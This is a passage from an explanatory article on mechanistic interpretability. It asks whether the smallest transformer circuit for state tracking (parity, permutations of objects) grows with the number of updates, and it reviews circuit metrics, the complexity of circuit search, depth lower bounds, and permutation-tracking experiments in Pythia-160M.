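# Whether the smallest circuit for tracking state in a transformer grows with the number of updates

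## Circuits, state updates and three ways to count size

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, a circuit is a subset of a network's parts that reproduces one of the network's behaviours. In a state-tracking task, the answer depends on a series of changes, such as balls trading places, someone flipping a light switch, or objects moving from box to box. The question here is whether a language model needs more of its parts to follow many changes than to follow a few.

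Suppose a model reads a list of swaps, such as "swap 1 and 3, swap 3 and 5", and then has to name the ball in some slot. A researcher feeds it inputs with 4 swaps, switches off one part after another, and ends up with 20 attention heads (an invented number) that give the same answers as the full model. She then runs those 20 heads on inputs with 40 swaps. If they still match the full model, the same heads are enough for any number of swaps, at least up to 40. If they don't, the model may be using more parts for more swaps, in which case the smallest circuit for 40 is larger than the smallest circuit for 4. The full model may also get 40 swaps wrong, but that alone doesn't count against the circuit, which is judged by whether it reproduces the model's answers, including the mistakes.

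No published study appears to plot the size of the smallest circuit against the number of swaps or other state updates. The evidence is indirect, and how to read it depends a good deal on how "size" and "smallest" are defined.

### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which it updates through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the stream. If x is the stream entering a layer's attention heads and h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are their outputs, then x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … is the stream that leaves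 them. A component can therefore use the output of any component in an earlier layer, but two heads in the same layer cannot use each other's outputs.

The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model widely used in this literature, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs across 12 layers. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) puts the number of edges at roughly 32,000, counting a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. (The query and the keys determine how strongly the head attends to each earlier position, and the values are what it carries over.) Some studies choose smaller components, down to single neurons inside the MLPs, so their circuit sizes can't be compared directly with a count of heads.

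*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers test what a subgraph does alone by switching off the rest of the graph, which is called ablation. A crude method sets every other output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They instead replaced each ablated head's output with its mean over sentences that have the same template but unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name is present but removes the information about which name it is.

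A third way, activation patching, takes the replacement from one specific other run of the model. Khadka's version uses a clean input that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted input with a name changed. The model runs on the clean input, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted run. Patching is also used to find circuits. Researchers copy one component's activation from one run into the other, check whether the output changes, and repeat this for other components.

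### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They tracked the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores the model gives to the two names, which averages 3.56.

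Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 heads in seven classes. In the main mechanism, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others pass this information to the last position, where it makes a final group, the name-mover heads, attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

Three tests followed, and later work has mostly kept their names. One of them, faithfulness, requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, where F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's with everything else ablated. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

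Faithfulness alone is not enough. Suppose a model runs two identical mechanisms in parallel and answers correctly if either one works. Either mechanism alone is perfectly faithful, but the model uses both. Completeness is meant to catch this by requiring that, for every subset K of the circuit C, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the model M do about the same damage, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small. Redundancy also arises in practice. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that had been nearly idle took over the copying.

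Testing every K is impractical because the number of subsets doubles with each added head. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search for the worst case found gaps as large as 3.09, most of the original 3.56, so the best-known circuit in the field fails the hardest version of its completeness test.

Minimality requires that for every head v there is some set K such that, once K has been knocked out, removing v as well makes a substantial difference. All 26 heads passed, some with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference. This rules out idle heads but does not show that 26 is the smallest possible number. Wang and colleagues also built a cruder circuit with roughly half as many heads and no backups. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, so it was at least as faithful, but it did worse on completeness under random and class-wise knockouts. Even in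 this much-studied case, the size of the circuit therefore depends on whether one requires completeness. Neither count includes the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout, although knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the behaviour.

Later studies define these terms differently. Khadka scores faithfulness as 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the model and the circuit, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and KL_cut is its value with every edge cut. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, instead divide the probability that the circuit gives to the correct token by the probability that the model gives it. That ratio can exceed 1 if the ablated neurons were on balance suppressing the answer. They define "completeness" as the share of the probability that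 remains when the circuit is ablated, so the ideal is 0. In one example from their small model of children's stories, an 11-neuron circuit kept 95% of the probability by itself, and the model without those neurons still kept 20%. A score of 0.9 can therefore mean different things in different studies, and two circuit sizes are comparable only if the same test produced them.

The same experiments include an earlier, smaller example of the 4-to-40 problem. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time ("Mary had a good day"), the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Some of the circuit's heads now attended to the extra mention. Wang and colleagues had found the circuit using sentences with exactly one repeated name, and they say their analysis does not cover the new case.

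### State tracking as a product of updates

A precise definition of state tracking comes from algebra. In the setting of Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, a text specifies a sequence of updates to the world, and the task is to say what state the world is in after all of them. Treat each update as an element m of a finite set with a multiplication that is associative and has an identity element (mathematicians call this a monoid). The final state is then the product

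m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ

and n is the number of updates.

The simplest interesting case is parity. The elements are 0 and 1, and multiplication is addition modulo 2. This describes a light switch that 1 flips and 0 leaves alone. The string 0011 gives 0 because the two flips cancel.

The state of a light switch depends only on the number of flips, but the arrangement of five objects also depends on the order in which they are swapped. If five balls sit in five slots and we swap the contents of slots 1 and 3, then those of slots 3 and 5, the ball from slot 1 ends up in slot 5. If we do the same two swaps in the other order, it ends up in slot 3. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to determine the final arrangement. Swaps are still associative, so the product of four swaps equals (m₁ · m₂) · (m₃ · m₄). A model can therefore combine neighbouring swaps first and then combine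 the results, as in an associative scan, instead of processing the list one swap at a time.

An input can get longer without containing more updates. "Swap 3 and 5" is one update but several tokens, and a paragraph about the weather between two trades in a story adds tokens but no updates. In a parity string, the model has to read the 0s even though they change nothing. The question at the end also determines which updates are relevant. In one example from Merrill and colleagues, five people each hold a coin, and Alice and Carl trade. If more trades follow and the question is who now has Carl's old coin, only the trades that involve that coin affect the answer. The model can't tell which ones those are without following the story, so irrelevant trades still take computation. An experiment that finds a larger circuit for longer inputs has to show that the additional updates caused the growth,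 not the extra text.

### Layers, components, and components at positions

One can measure the size of a circuit in three ways, and as n grows they need not move together.

Layers spanned is the number of layers from the circuit's first component to its last. It reflects how many steps must happen in sequence. In the indirect-object circuit, one branch runs through four kinds of head, each dependent on the output of the one before. A head cannot use the output of another head in the same layer, so this branch needs at least four layers, however many heads each layer has.

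The shared count includes each component once, however many token positions use it. By this count, the indirect-object circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads (18%). A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the shared count has a maximum that does not depend on the input. For GPT-2 small, that maximum is 156 if one counts heads and MLPs.

The unrolled count includes a component once for each position where the behaviour needs it. Wang and colleagues also report their circuit this way, as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. This is much lower than 18% because most heads in the circuit matter at only one position. For instance, the name-mover heads matter at the last token, and the duplicate detectors matter at the second "John". The unrolled count has no fixed maximum, since a longer input has more positions.

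Three hypothetical mechanisms illustrate the difference. In the first, one head at the last position attends evenly to all the flips of a light switch, and a single MLP determines whether the number of flips is odd. Going from 4 flips to 40 changes none of the three measures, although each new flip adds a key edge and a value edge if edges are counted by position. In the second, one head acts at every swap and records at that position what the swap does. For n swaps, the shared count for that job is 1 and the unrolled count is n. In the third, each layer carries out one swap, in order. All three measures then grow with n, and GPT-2 small would run out of layers after twelve swaps.

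A growing unrolled count is therefore weak evidence of anything, because any procedure that does some work at each item will show it, much as a loop in a program takes more steps on a longer list without the program getting longer. Growth in the shared count is more interesting because it would mean that the model has separate parts for separate stretches of the task. Such growth has to stop somewhere. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) argues that a model that learned a different parity algorithm for each input length would fail past some length, because its capacity is finite. Sun doesn't specify that length, and the shared count could grow a lot before reaching 156 components (or 32,000 edges).

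A flat shared count is also less informative when the unit is coarse. An MLP counts as one component whether the behaviour uses ten of its neurons or a thousand. A model could use new neurons in the same few MLPs for each extra swap, and a study that counts heads and MLPs would report no growth.

### Finding circuits position by position

Most automatic search methods return shared circuits, in which any included edge is included at every position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) examined the drawbacks of this in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*.

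The methods they build on give every edge a score, an estimate of how much the result would change if that edge carried its value from a different input. For an edge from component u to component v the estimate is

(z*ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥM(x)

where zᵤ is the output of u on the input x, z*ᵤ its output on the other input, and ∇ᵥM(x) the sensitivity of the result M to what v receives. Adding up these scores over all positions goes wrong in two ways. An edge that strongly helps at one position and strongly hurts at another can come out near zero and drop from the circuit. And an edge with a slight effect everywhere can outrank one that is decisive at a single position. In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the top 1% of edges changed by 17.1% depending on whether opposite signs could cancel, against 3.9% between different samples of the data under a single method. For the other error the figures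 were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Cancellation seems likely to be a serious problem in state tracking. A swap that moves the ball towards the final slot and a later swap that moves it away plausibly push the answer in opposite directions through the same head. More swaps give more chances for this, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

Haklay and colleagues score each edge separately at each position and add edges for attention between positions. On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, their circuits were about as faithful as position-blind ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of the reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a position-blind circuit that includes an edge must include it at every position. The result still shows that few of those positions matter.

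Scores by position are easy to average if all inputs have the same length and layout. For other inputs, Haklay and colleagues introduce schemas. A schema divides each input into labelled spans in a fixed order, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both fill the span "subject". The search runs on an abstract graph with one position per span. For testing, each abstract edge expands into all the matching edges between tokens in the real input. Span lengths vary between examples, so the expanded circuits vary in size, and Haklay and colleagues report sizes averaged over examples.

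The same spans have to occur in the same order in every example, so if each swap has its own span, inputs with 4 swaps and inputs with 40 have different abstract graphs and no common circuit to compare. Putting all the swaps into a single span makes the examples line up, but then the expanded circuit grows with n automatically, even when the abstract circuit stays the same, and the sum hides differences between the third swap and the thirtieth. A schema designed for repeated events would have to match swaps in the short input to swaps in the long one, for example first to first or last to last, and that choice already assumes something about the algorithm.

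### Why "minimal" usually means "smallest found so far"

GPT-2 small has 2¹⁵⁶ subsets of heads and MLPs, about 9 × 10⁴⁶, which is too many to try them all to find its smallest circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) concluded that cleverer searches mostly won't solve the problem either. They studied MLPs, with neurons as the units. Deciding whether some circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on one given input is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case and that most computer scientists expect none ever will. Requiring agreement on all possible inputs is harder still. The problem remains hard in shallow networks, and even approximating the smallest size is hard under the five schemes they tried. These results concern worst cases, and finding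 circuits in trained networks may be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence suggests otherwise. Transformers contain MLPs, so the results are relevant to searches for neuron-level circuits there, but they do not strictly cover circuits of whole heads.

In practice, researchers find circuits by pruning. ACDC, a 2023 algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, goes through the graph and removes each component whose removal changes the output only a little. According to Adolfi and colleagues, a procedure like this is good at finding what they call quasi-minimal circuits, which contain at least one necessary component and possibly many unnecessary ones.

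How far that may lie from the true minimum is easiest to see in a toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes whose outputs it combines by exclusive or (⊕, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, so that anything combined with itself cancels):

| Node | Output |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
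| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ each |
| v₆ | x₂ ⊕ x₂, always 0 |

The pairs cancel, and the whole network outputs x₂. Hadad and colleagues identify four circuits that do the same, each minimal in some sense. The set {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is quasi-minimal. No single node can be removed from {v₁, v₂, v₃}, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together. No node or group of nodes can be removed from {v₂, v₄}. The smallest possible circuit is {v₁}. The four circuits have 5, 3, 2 and 1 nodes, respectively.

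On this network, the one-at-a-time search removes v₆ and then stops. Removing any one of the remaining nodes, v₁ to v₅, breaks the output, so trying them in a different order or making more passes does not help. The search therefore returns five nodes, although one would be enough. The example also shows that a minimal circuit need not be unique. The pairs {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅} all compute x₂, and testing the output alone cannot determine which pair the network "really" uses.

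Real searches show a similar spread. Khadka trained a program to prune GPT-2 small and applied it to a simple syllogism task. Without further training, it returned a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.826. After a short round of further training, it returned one of 290 edges with a faithfulness of 0.920. Sun notes that the circuit a search finds can also be highly sensitive to the performance metric and to the threshold at which pruning stops. Plotting circuit size against n would therefore require keeping the metric, threshold, search method and kind of ablation fixed.

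Circuit searches can therefore limit how large the smallest circuit might be, but they can't show that it grows. The size of any circuit a search returns is only an upper bound, because a smaller circuit may exist. If the same 30 heads match the model at 4, 10 and 40 swaps, the smallest circuit has at most 30 heads at each of those lengths, even if no one has found it. If the search instead returns 30 heads at 4 swaps and 60 at 40, the smallest circuit may have grown, or the search may have done worse on the longer inputs. Establishing growth requires a lower bound, meaning an argument that no small circuit could do the job at 40 swaps, and pruning never provides one.

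## How many layers and neurons the task itself requires

The task itself can set a lower bound on the size of the circuit. If no transformer with fewer than six layers can follow 40 swaps, then no circuit that follows 40 swaps can span fewer than six layers, whatever a pruning algorithm returns. Theorists study what a task requires by building solutions by hand and then trying to prove that nothing smaller would work. They have had much more success building solutions than proving that smaller ones are impossible.

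### Combining updates in pairs

The standard construction is the associative scan. For eight updates it takes three rounds:

| Round | Products available afterwards | Compositions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m₁m₂, m₃m₄, m₅m₆, m₇m₈ | 4 |
| 2 | m₁…m₄, m₅…m₈ | 2 |
| 3 | m₁…m₈ | 1 |

That makes 7 compositions. With 64 updates, the six rounds contain 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 compositions, for a total of 63. In general, a scan over n updates needs n − 1 compositions and about log₂ n rounds.

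Suppose each update is a single token and each round takes one transformer layer. In the first layer, a head at position 2 copies m₁ from position 1, and the MLP turns the pair into its product. The same happens at positions 4, 6 and 8. The head in the second layer attends two positions back, and the one in the third attends four back. Five balls have 120 possible arrangements, so the MLP must map each of 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs to its product, but that number doesn't depend on the length of the list.

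With one head and one MLP per layer, the shared count is 6 components for 8 updates and 12 for 64. Each composition uses a head and an MLP at one position, so the unrolled count is 14 for 8 updates and 126 for 64. The same algorithm therefore grows logarithmically in layers and in shared count, and linearly in unrolled count. (If the model has to report the state after every update and not just at the end, the simplest version takes 17 compositions for 8 updates and 321 for 64, in the same number of layers.)

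The shared count grows even though every round performs the same operation. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so each round needs its own head and MLP, unlike in a looped model, which runs one block of layers repeatedly. Pruning the six-layer version on lists of 8 updates removes layers four to six, because they have nothing left to combine. The remaining circuit is perfectly faithful on those lists, but on 64 updates it returns the product of only the last 8. A circuit found on short inputs can thus fail on long ones even though the model uses the same algorithm for both.

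A real transformer probably needs more than one layer per round. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) constructs one that tracks any system with finitely many states over n updates in 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, which is 17 layers for 8 updates and 29 for 64. The additional layers compute which positions take part in a round and clear old values from the residual stream. By this formula, the construction can handle up to 64 updates with 32 layers (the paper's introduction says 107, which doesn't match the formula), but only two with the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. A better construction might handle many more.

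### One layer per update, or a few layers for any number

The obvious alternative to a scan is to process the list in order, computing each new state from the previous state and the next input, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that information in a transformer flows only from shallower layers to deeper ones, so sₜ must be computed in a deeper layer than sₜ₋₁. Eight updates therefore take 8 layers and 64 updates take 64, and the shared count grows at the same rate.

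Some tasks permit a shortcut whose depth doesn't depend on n. In the light-switch example, the averaging head computes the fraction of tokens that are flips. Multiplying that fraction by the length of the list gives the number of flips, and one MLP is enough to get from there to the light's final state.

The circuit never has more than one head and one MLP, but its number of neurons grows linearly with the number of flips. As the number of flips goes from 0 to n, the answer alternates between "off" and "on", so the MLP has to produce a zigzag with n − 1 bends. A neuron with the common ReLU activation (which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise) adds only one bend. A single hidden layer that receives just the count therefore needs at least 7 neurons for 8 flips and 63 for 64.

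Using more layers avoids even this growth. Merrill and Sabharwal's paper gives a seven-layer method for division with remainder that looks up the answer. For parity, every position in the text computes whether its own position number is odd or even. If the last position has counted 23 flips, it attends to position 23 and copies "odd" from there. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives an eight-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo any prime in this idealised setting, and parity is the case where the prime is 2. Neither the number of layers nor the number of neurons depends on n, but the model must store its numbers with about log n bits.

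Three objects need only a little more than a light switch. Mathematicians write S₃ for their six arrangements. Number the slots 0, 1 and 2. Every rearrangement then sends the ball in slot x to εx + a modulo 3, where ε is 1 or −1 and a is 0, 1 or 2. Swapping slots 0 and 1, for example, sends x to −x + 1. After n updates, the ball that started in slot x is in slot

Pₙ · (x + P₁a₁ + P₂a₂ + … + Pₙaₙ) modulo 3

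where Pᵢ is the product of the signs ε₁ to εᵢ. Each Pᵢ depends only on whether the number of minus signs so far is odd, which is the light-switch problem. Once every position has its Pᵢ, the rest is addition modulo 3. Two eight-layer modules in a row are enough, so S₃ takes 16 layers for any n. Merrill and Sabharwal's scan already needs 17 for five updates.

This works because S₃ is solvable, meaning it can be broken down in steps into counters that wrap around. Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers have constant-depth solutions for all solvable systems and logarithmic-depth solutions for every finite system, according to *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026). The constant-depth solutions can require more width.

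### Five objects and an open problem in complexity theory

The group of arrangements of four objects is still solvable, but S₅, the group of arrangements of five, is not. S₅ contains A₅, the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, and A₅ cannot be broken down into wrap-around counters.

The consequences for transformers depend on two classes of problems from the theory of Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates and are unrelated to the circuits that researchers find inside models. TC⁰ contains the problems that these networks can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length n. The gates can take any number of inputs, and some can test whether at least k of their inputs are 1. NC¹ contains the problems that networks of two-input gates can solve with a number of layers proportional to log n. Every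 problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger.

Tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC¹. Merrill and colleagues show that tracking a chess game is just as hard if the notation gives only the start and target square of each move, because the moves of five pieces can encode any series of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. So if such a transformer could track five objects through any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

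No one has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, or even that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. The impossibility result for S₅ therefore depends on the conjecture that the two classes differ, which few in the field doubt. If the conjecture holds, the averaging transformers that *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* studies can track the solvable systems, and no others, over all lengths. For example, they can follow program statements like x = x + 5, but not arbitrary sequences of swaps among five variables.

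Experiments with small models fit this picture. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences from A₅, with the running product as the label at each token. For each size they recorded the longest prefix on which the best of several models still reached 95% accuracy. At a width of 512 and depths from 6 to 24 layers, the best-fitting line was

number of layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

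which gives about 13 layers for 64 updates and roughly 5 more for each doubling. At a fixed depth of 6 layers, doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 moved the fitted limit only from 23 updates to 30. These are sizes at which training succeeded. A shallower model that could do the task in principle may exist without gradient descent finding it, and the experiments didn't look at which parts of the successful models did the work.

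### What happens without depth

Marchetti and colleagues studied networks that have almost no depth. Theirs are MLPs with a single hidden layer, which receive all k elements of a sequence at once and have to output their product. Each hidden neuron adds up one number from every element and applies a polynomial of degree k, in the simplest case just the k-th power. The neurons therefore add the inputs together, while the task requires multiplying them, and the network has to combine several neurons to get rid of the unwanted terms. For two inputs, two neurons are enough:

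(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 4z₁z₂

For k inputs the same trick takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, and a known theorem in algebra shows that fewer won't work if the activation is exactly the k-th power. Forming one product therefore takes 128 neurons for 8 inputs and about 9 × 10¹⁸ for 64. For addition modulo an odd number p, a width of (k + 1) · 2ᵏ⁻¹ · (p − 1)/2 is enough for the whole task, so 2,304 neurons can add eight numbers modulo 5. Marchetti and colleagues label this width a lower bound in a chart of their 2,205 training runs, but their derivation shows only that it is sufficient. The runs are consistent with the exponential scaling, though narrower networks often reached good partial solutions.

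With more layers the problem mostly disappears. The same paper gives a deeper MLP that composes neighbouring elements in pairs. It uses log₂ k layers and k − 1 blocks of neurons, and the size of each block doesn't depend on k. This MLP has no token positions to reuse its weights across, so every composition needs its own block and the total number of neurons grows linearly with k. A recurrent network applies the same weights to one element after another, so it needs only one block, run for k steps.

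None of these networks is a transformer. Addition modulo 5 needs exponentially many neurons in one of them, but a fixed number of components in a transformer that can count flips and look up remainders. The exponential bound applies to networks that must multiply k separate inputs in a single step, so it doesn't carry over to attention heads.

### Following chains of references

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, derive a bound for transformers that doesn't wait for complexity theorists. They draw each problem as a graph, with a node for every state of every object and an arrow wherever one state determines another. Say the apple is in box A. Someone moves the contents of A to box B, puts a book into A, and then moves the contents of B to A. What is in A at the end depends on what B contained, which depends on what A contained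 at the start. The longest chain has two links, although there were three updates. If D is the number of links in the longest chain, their theorem gives a minimum of

⌈log₂(D + 1)⌉

attention layers, so 2 in this example, 3 for a chain of four links and 6 for a chain of forty.

They tested this with sequences of 128 numbers in 16 blocks, where each number after the first block points to one in the block before. The model has to follow chains of up to 15 pointers back, for which the theorem requires four layers. GPT-2-style models with one to five layers reached average accuracies of 49.9%, 77.6%, 90.9%, 98.5% and 100%. In a harder version of a task about objects in boxes, with up to 31 operations and a predicted minimum of five layers, models with two to five layers got 58.8%, 84.8%, 94.3% and 97.0% of the examples entirely right. Accuracy rose with depth as predicted, but without a sharp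 jump at the predicted minimum.

The theorem assumes that a layer can connect two nodes only if an arrow already joins them. This seems reasonable for the pointer task, since a model can't find where a pointer leads after two steps without first finding where it leads after one. Fagnou and colleagues also modified the attention mechanism so that a single layer adds up chains of every length, and a one-layer model with this change solved the pointer task perfectly.

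But the assumption rules out the shortcuts that make other tasks easy. In the light-switch problem, each state depends on the one before, so 1,000 flips form a chain of 1,000 links, and the formula gives a minimum of ten layers. The construction for addition modulo a prime uses eight layers, and the averaging head followed by a wide MLP uses one. A long chain of dependencies therefore shows that a transformer needs many layers only if the model can't skip links. Whether it can depends on the algebra of the updates.

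*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives a steeper bound for a related task. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on facts about invented people ("Jennifer's instructor is Robert") and then asked questions such as who the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer is. To answer a question with k hops, the model has to retrieve k facts from its weights and chain them together. In a model that had mastered four hops, the intermediate people appeared one after another from shallow to deep layers. Yao and colleagues report that the required number of layers grows linearly with k, and they explain this with a lower bound. The bound depends on an assumption about attention patterns, so it doesn't rule out every transformer with fewer layers. The experiments cover only two, three and four hops, which is too short a range to distinguish linear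 growth from slower growth.

One likely reason this grows linearly, when a scan needs only log n layers, is that relations between people don't compress as swaps do. The product of any number of swaps of five balls is one of 120 arrangements, and the model can represent it in the same way as a single swap. But "the teacher of the instructor of" is a new relation. In the larger dataset, with 20 relations and 100 people at the starting level, combining two relations in advance would take a table of 20 × 20 × 100 = 40,000 answers. Finding Robert first and looking up his teacher in a later layer takes less storage. Merrill and Sabharwal raise a similar doubt about their own result. The result extends to any updates that a fixed number of layers can combine in pairs, but for matrices whose entries or dimensions grow with the input, they don't know whether a transformer can do even the pairwise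 step.

Longer chains also require more training data. On this dataset, learning four hops required 100 times as many training questions as learning two. Mozer and colleagues make the general point that the logarithmic results prove that a solution exists, not that training finds it.

### From the task to the circuit

Suppose a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit by replacing it with averages, and the circuit still gives the right answers for 40 updates. The ablated parts contribute only constants, so the circuit is in effect a smaller transformer that solves the task. Any lower bound that holds for all such transformers therefore holds for the circuit. If the task requires six attention layers, the circuit must have at least one head in each of six layers.

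That falls far short of showing that the smallest circuit grows, which would require a lower bound at 40 updates larger than a circuit that already works at 4. If, hypothetically, 20 heads suffice for 4 swaps and Fagnou and colleagues' assumption holds, 40 swaps in one chain require at least six heads. This isn't evidence of growth, because the circuit for 4 swaps already has 20. The bound wouldn't force the circuit beyond 20 heads until the chain had about a million links, and long before that it would require more layers than GPT-2 small has. Logarithmic bounds are much more informative about the number of layers a circuit spans. A circuit that handles 4 swaps within three layers would have to span at least six for 40.

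The method of ablation also affects how small the circuit can be. In activation patching, if the second input shares 39 of its 40 swaps with the first, the values patched in from it can contain the results of most of the computation. The circuit then has to transmit only the effect of the one swap that differs, so it may be smaller than any network that solves the task alone, and a lower bound on the task doesn't apply to it.

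Even if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the result for S₅ shows only that no single depth works for every length. It doesn't establish the length at which a given depth fails, and for any one length some fixed network can do the task, if only by storing all the answers. The theory doesn't rule out a 12-layer model that tracks both 4 and 40 swaps with the same 30 heads. Membership in TC⁰ doesn't imply constant size either, since the class allows size to grow polynomially with length. Real models also calculate with a fixed number of bits. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* notes that, under one common model of rounding, standard fixed-precision transformers can't track even a light switch over unlimited lengths. This limit doesn't prevent them from tracking a short sequence, such as ten flips.

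The argument from task to circuit also assumes that the circuit solves the task, but a faithful circuit of a model that fails the task will fail too. If a model ignores all but the last three swaps, its smallest circuit for 40 swaps could be the same as for 3, and it would be faithful while getting most answers wrong. The circuit could even shrink with n if the model guesses on long lists instead of tracking the swaps. This is plausible for pretrained models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports that the open models it tested, including two with 7 billion parameters, fail completely on problems in the class of S₅, and that leading commercial models drop to near zero on its hardest ones.

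The bounds barely constrain models that are right most of the time. In the pointer experiment, three-layer models averaged 90.9% accuracy, although the stated minimum is four layers. Half of the positions have chains of at most seven links, which three layers can cover. A search that accepts any circuit with 90% accuracy on such a mixture of short and long chains could return one that is too shallow for the longest chains.

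## Permutation tracking in Pythia and GPT-2

Merrill and Sabharwal measured how many layers a transformer needed for training to succeed, but did not examine how the successful models worked internally. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on nearly the same task, examined how the models solved it, and found patterns that resemble the associative scan.

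They generated a million different sequences of 100 rearrangements, both for three objects (S₃) and for five (S₅), and kept 10% for analysis. Each token is one update, which can be any rearrangement, not only a swap, so there are 6 possible updates for three objects and 120 for five. After every token, the model has to output the current arrangement.

Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small model from a family of openly released language models, with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Li and colleagues took the version already trained on ordinary text and trained it on the sequences for 20 epochs. They repeated parts of the work with GPT-2, with other model sizes, and with models that had not first been trained on text.

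A transformer can't attend to later tokens, so its computation at the eighth token is the same whether the sequence stops there or continues for another 92 tokens. Each 100-token sequence therefore contains a problem of every length from 1 to 100, and one can compare 8 updates with 64 in a single run.

### Patching a prefix

The main tool is a form of activation patching called prefix patching. It starts with a clean sequence and a corrupted copy that differs only in the first update. Because every permutation can be undone, changing the first one always changes the final state. The model runs on the corrupted sequence up to some layer. The experimenter then replaces the residual stream at that layer for the first k positions (the prefix) with the values from the clean run, and the remaining layers run on the result.

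If the model now gives the clean answer, the prefix still contained something about the first update that the last position had yet to collect. If the answer stays corrupted, that information had already moved beyond the prefix. The score is the normalized logit difference,

NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. Suppose LD is 6 in the clean run and −6 in the corrupted run (invented numbers). A patched run with an LD of 6 then scores 1, which means that the patch fully restored the clean answer. An LD of −6 scores 0, and an LD of 0 scores 0.5. Repeating this for every layer and every prefix length gives a grid of scores.

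Li and colleagues predicted the grid that each of four algorithms would produce. For each algorithm, they also predicted the results of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read the current state from the residual stream at one position. The table gives the idealised predictions for 100 updates, with one step of the algorithm per layer.

| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that restores the clean answer after layer l | States a probe can read after layer l |
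|---|---|---|
| Sequential | l + 1 tokens | about l% |
| Parallel | 1 token until the shortcut is complete, then the whole sequence | all, once the shortcut is complete |
| Associative | 2ˡ tokens | about 2ˡ%, up to 100% |
| Parity-associative | 2ˡ tokens if both answers have the same parity, otherwise as for parallel | about 2ˡ%, but parity much earlier |

The sequential algorithm processes one update per layer. The parallel algorithm is a constant-depth shortcut, but a shortcut that works for arbitrarily long sequences is known only for S₃. The associative algorithm is the scan. After five layers, a probe should recover about 5% of the states in a sequential model and about 32% in an associative one.

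A 12-layer model that tracks 100 updates can't be using the sequential algorithm throughout, regardless of the patching results. Those results are more informative about S₃, where either a constant-depth shortcut or a scan could fit in the model.

### Two mechanisms in the trained models

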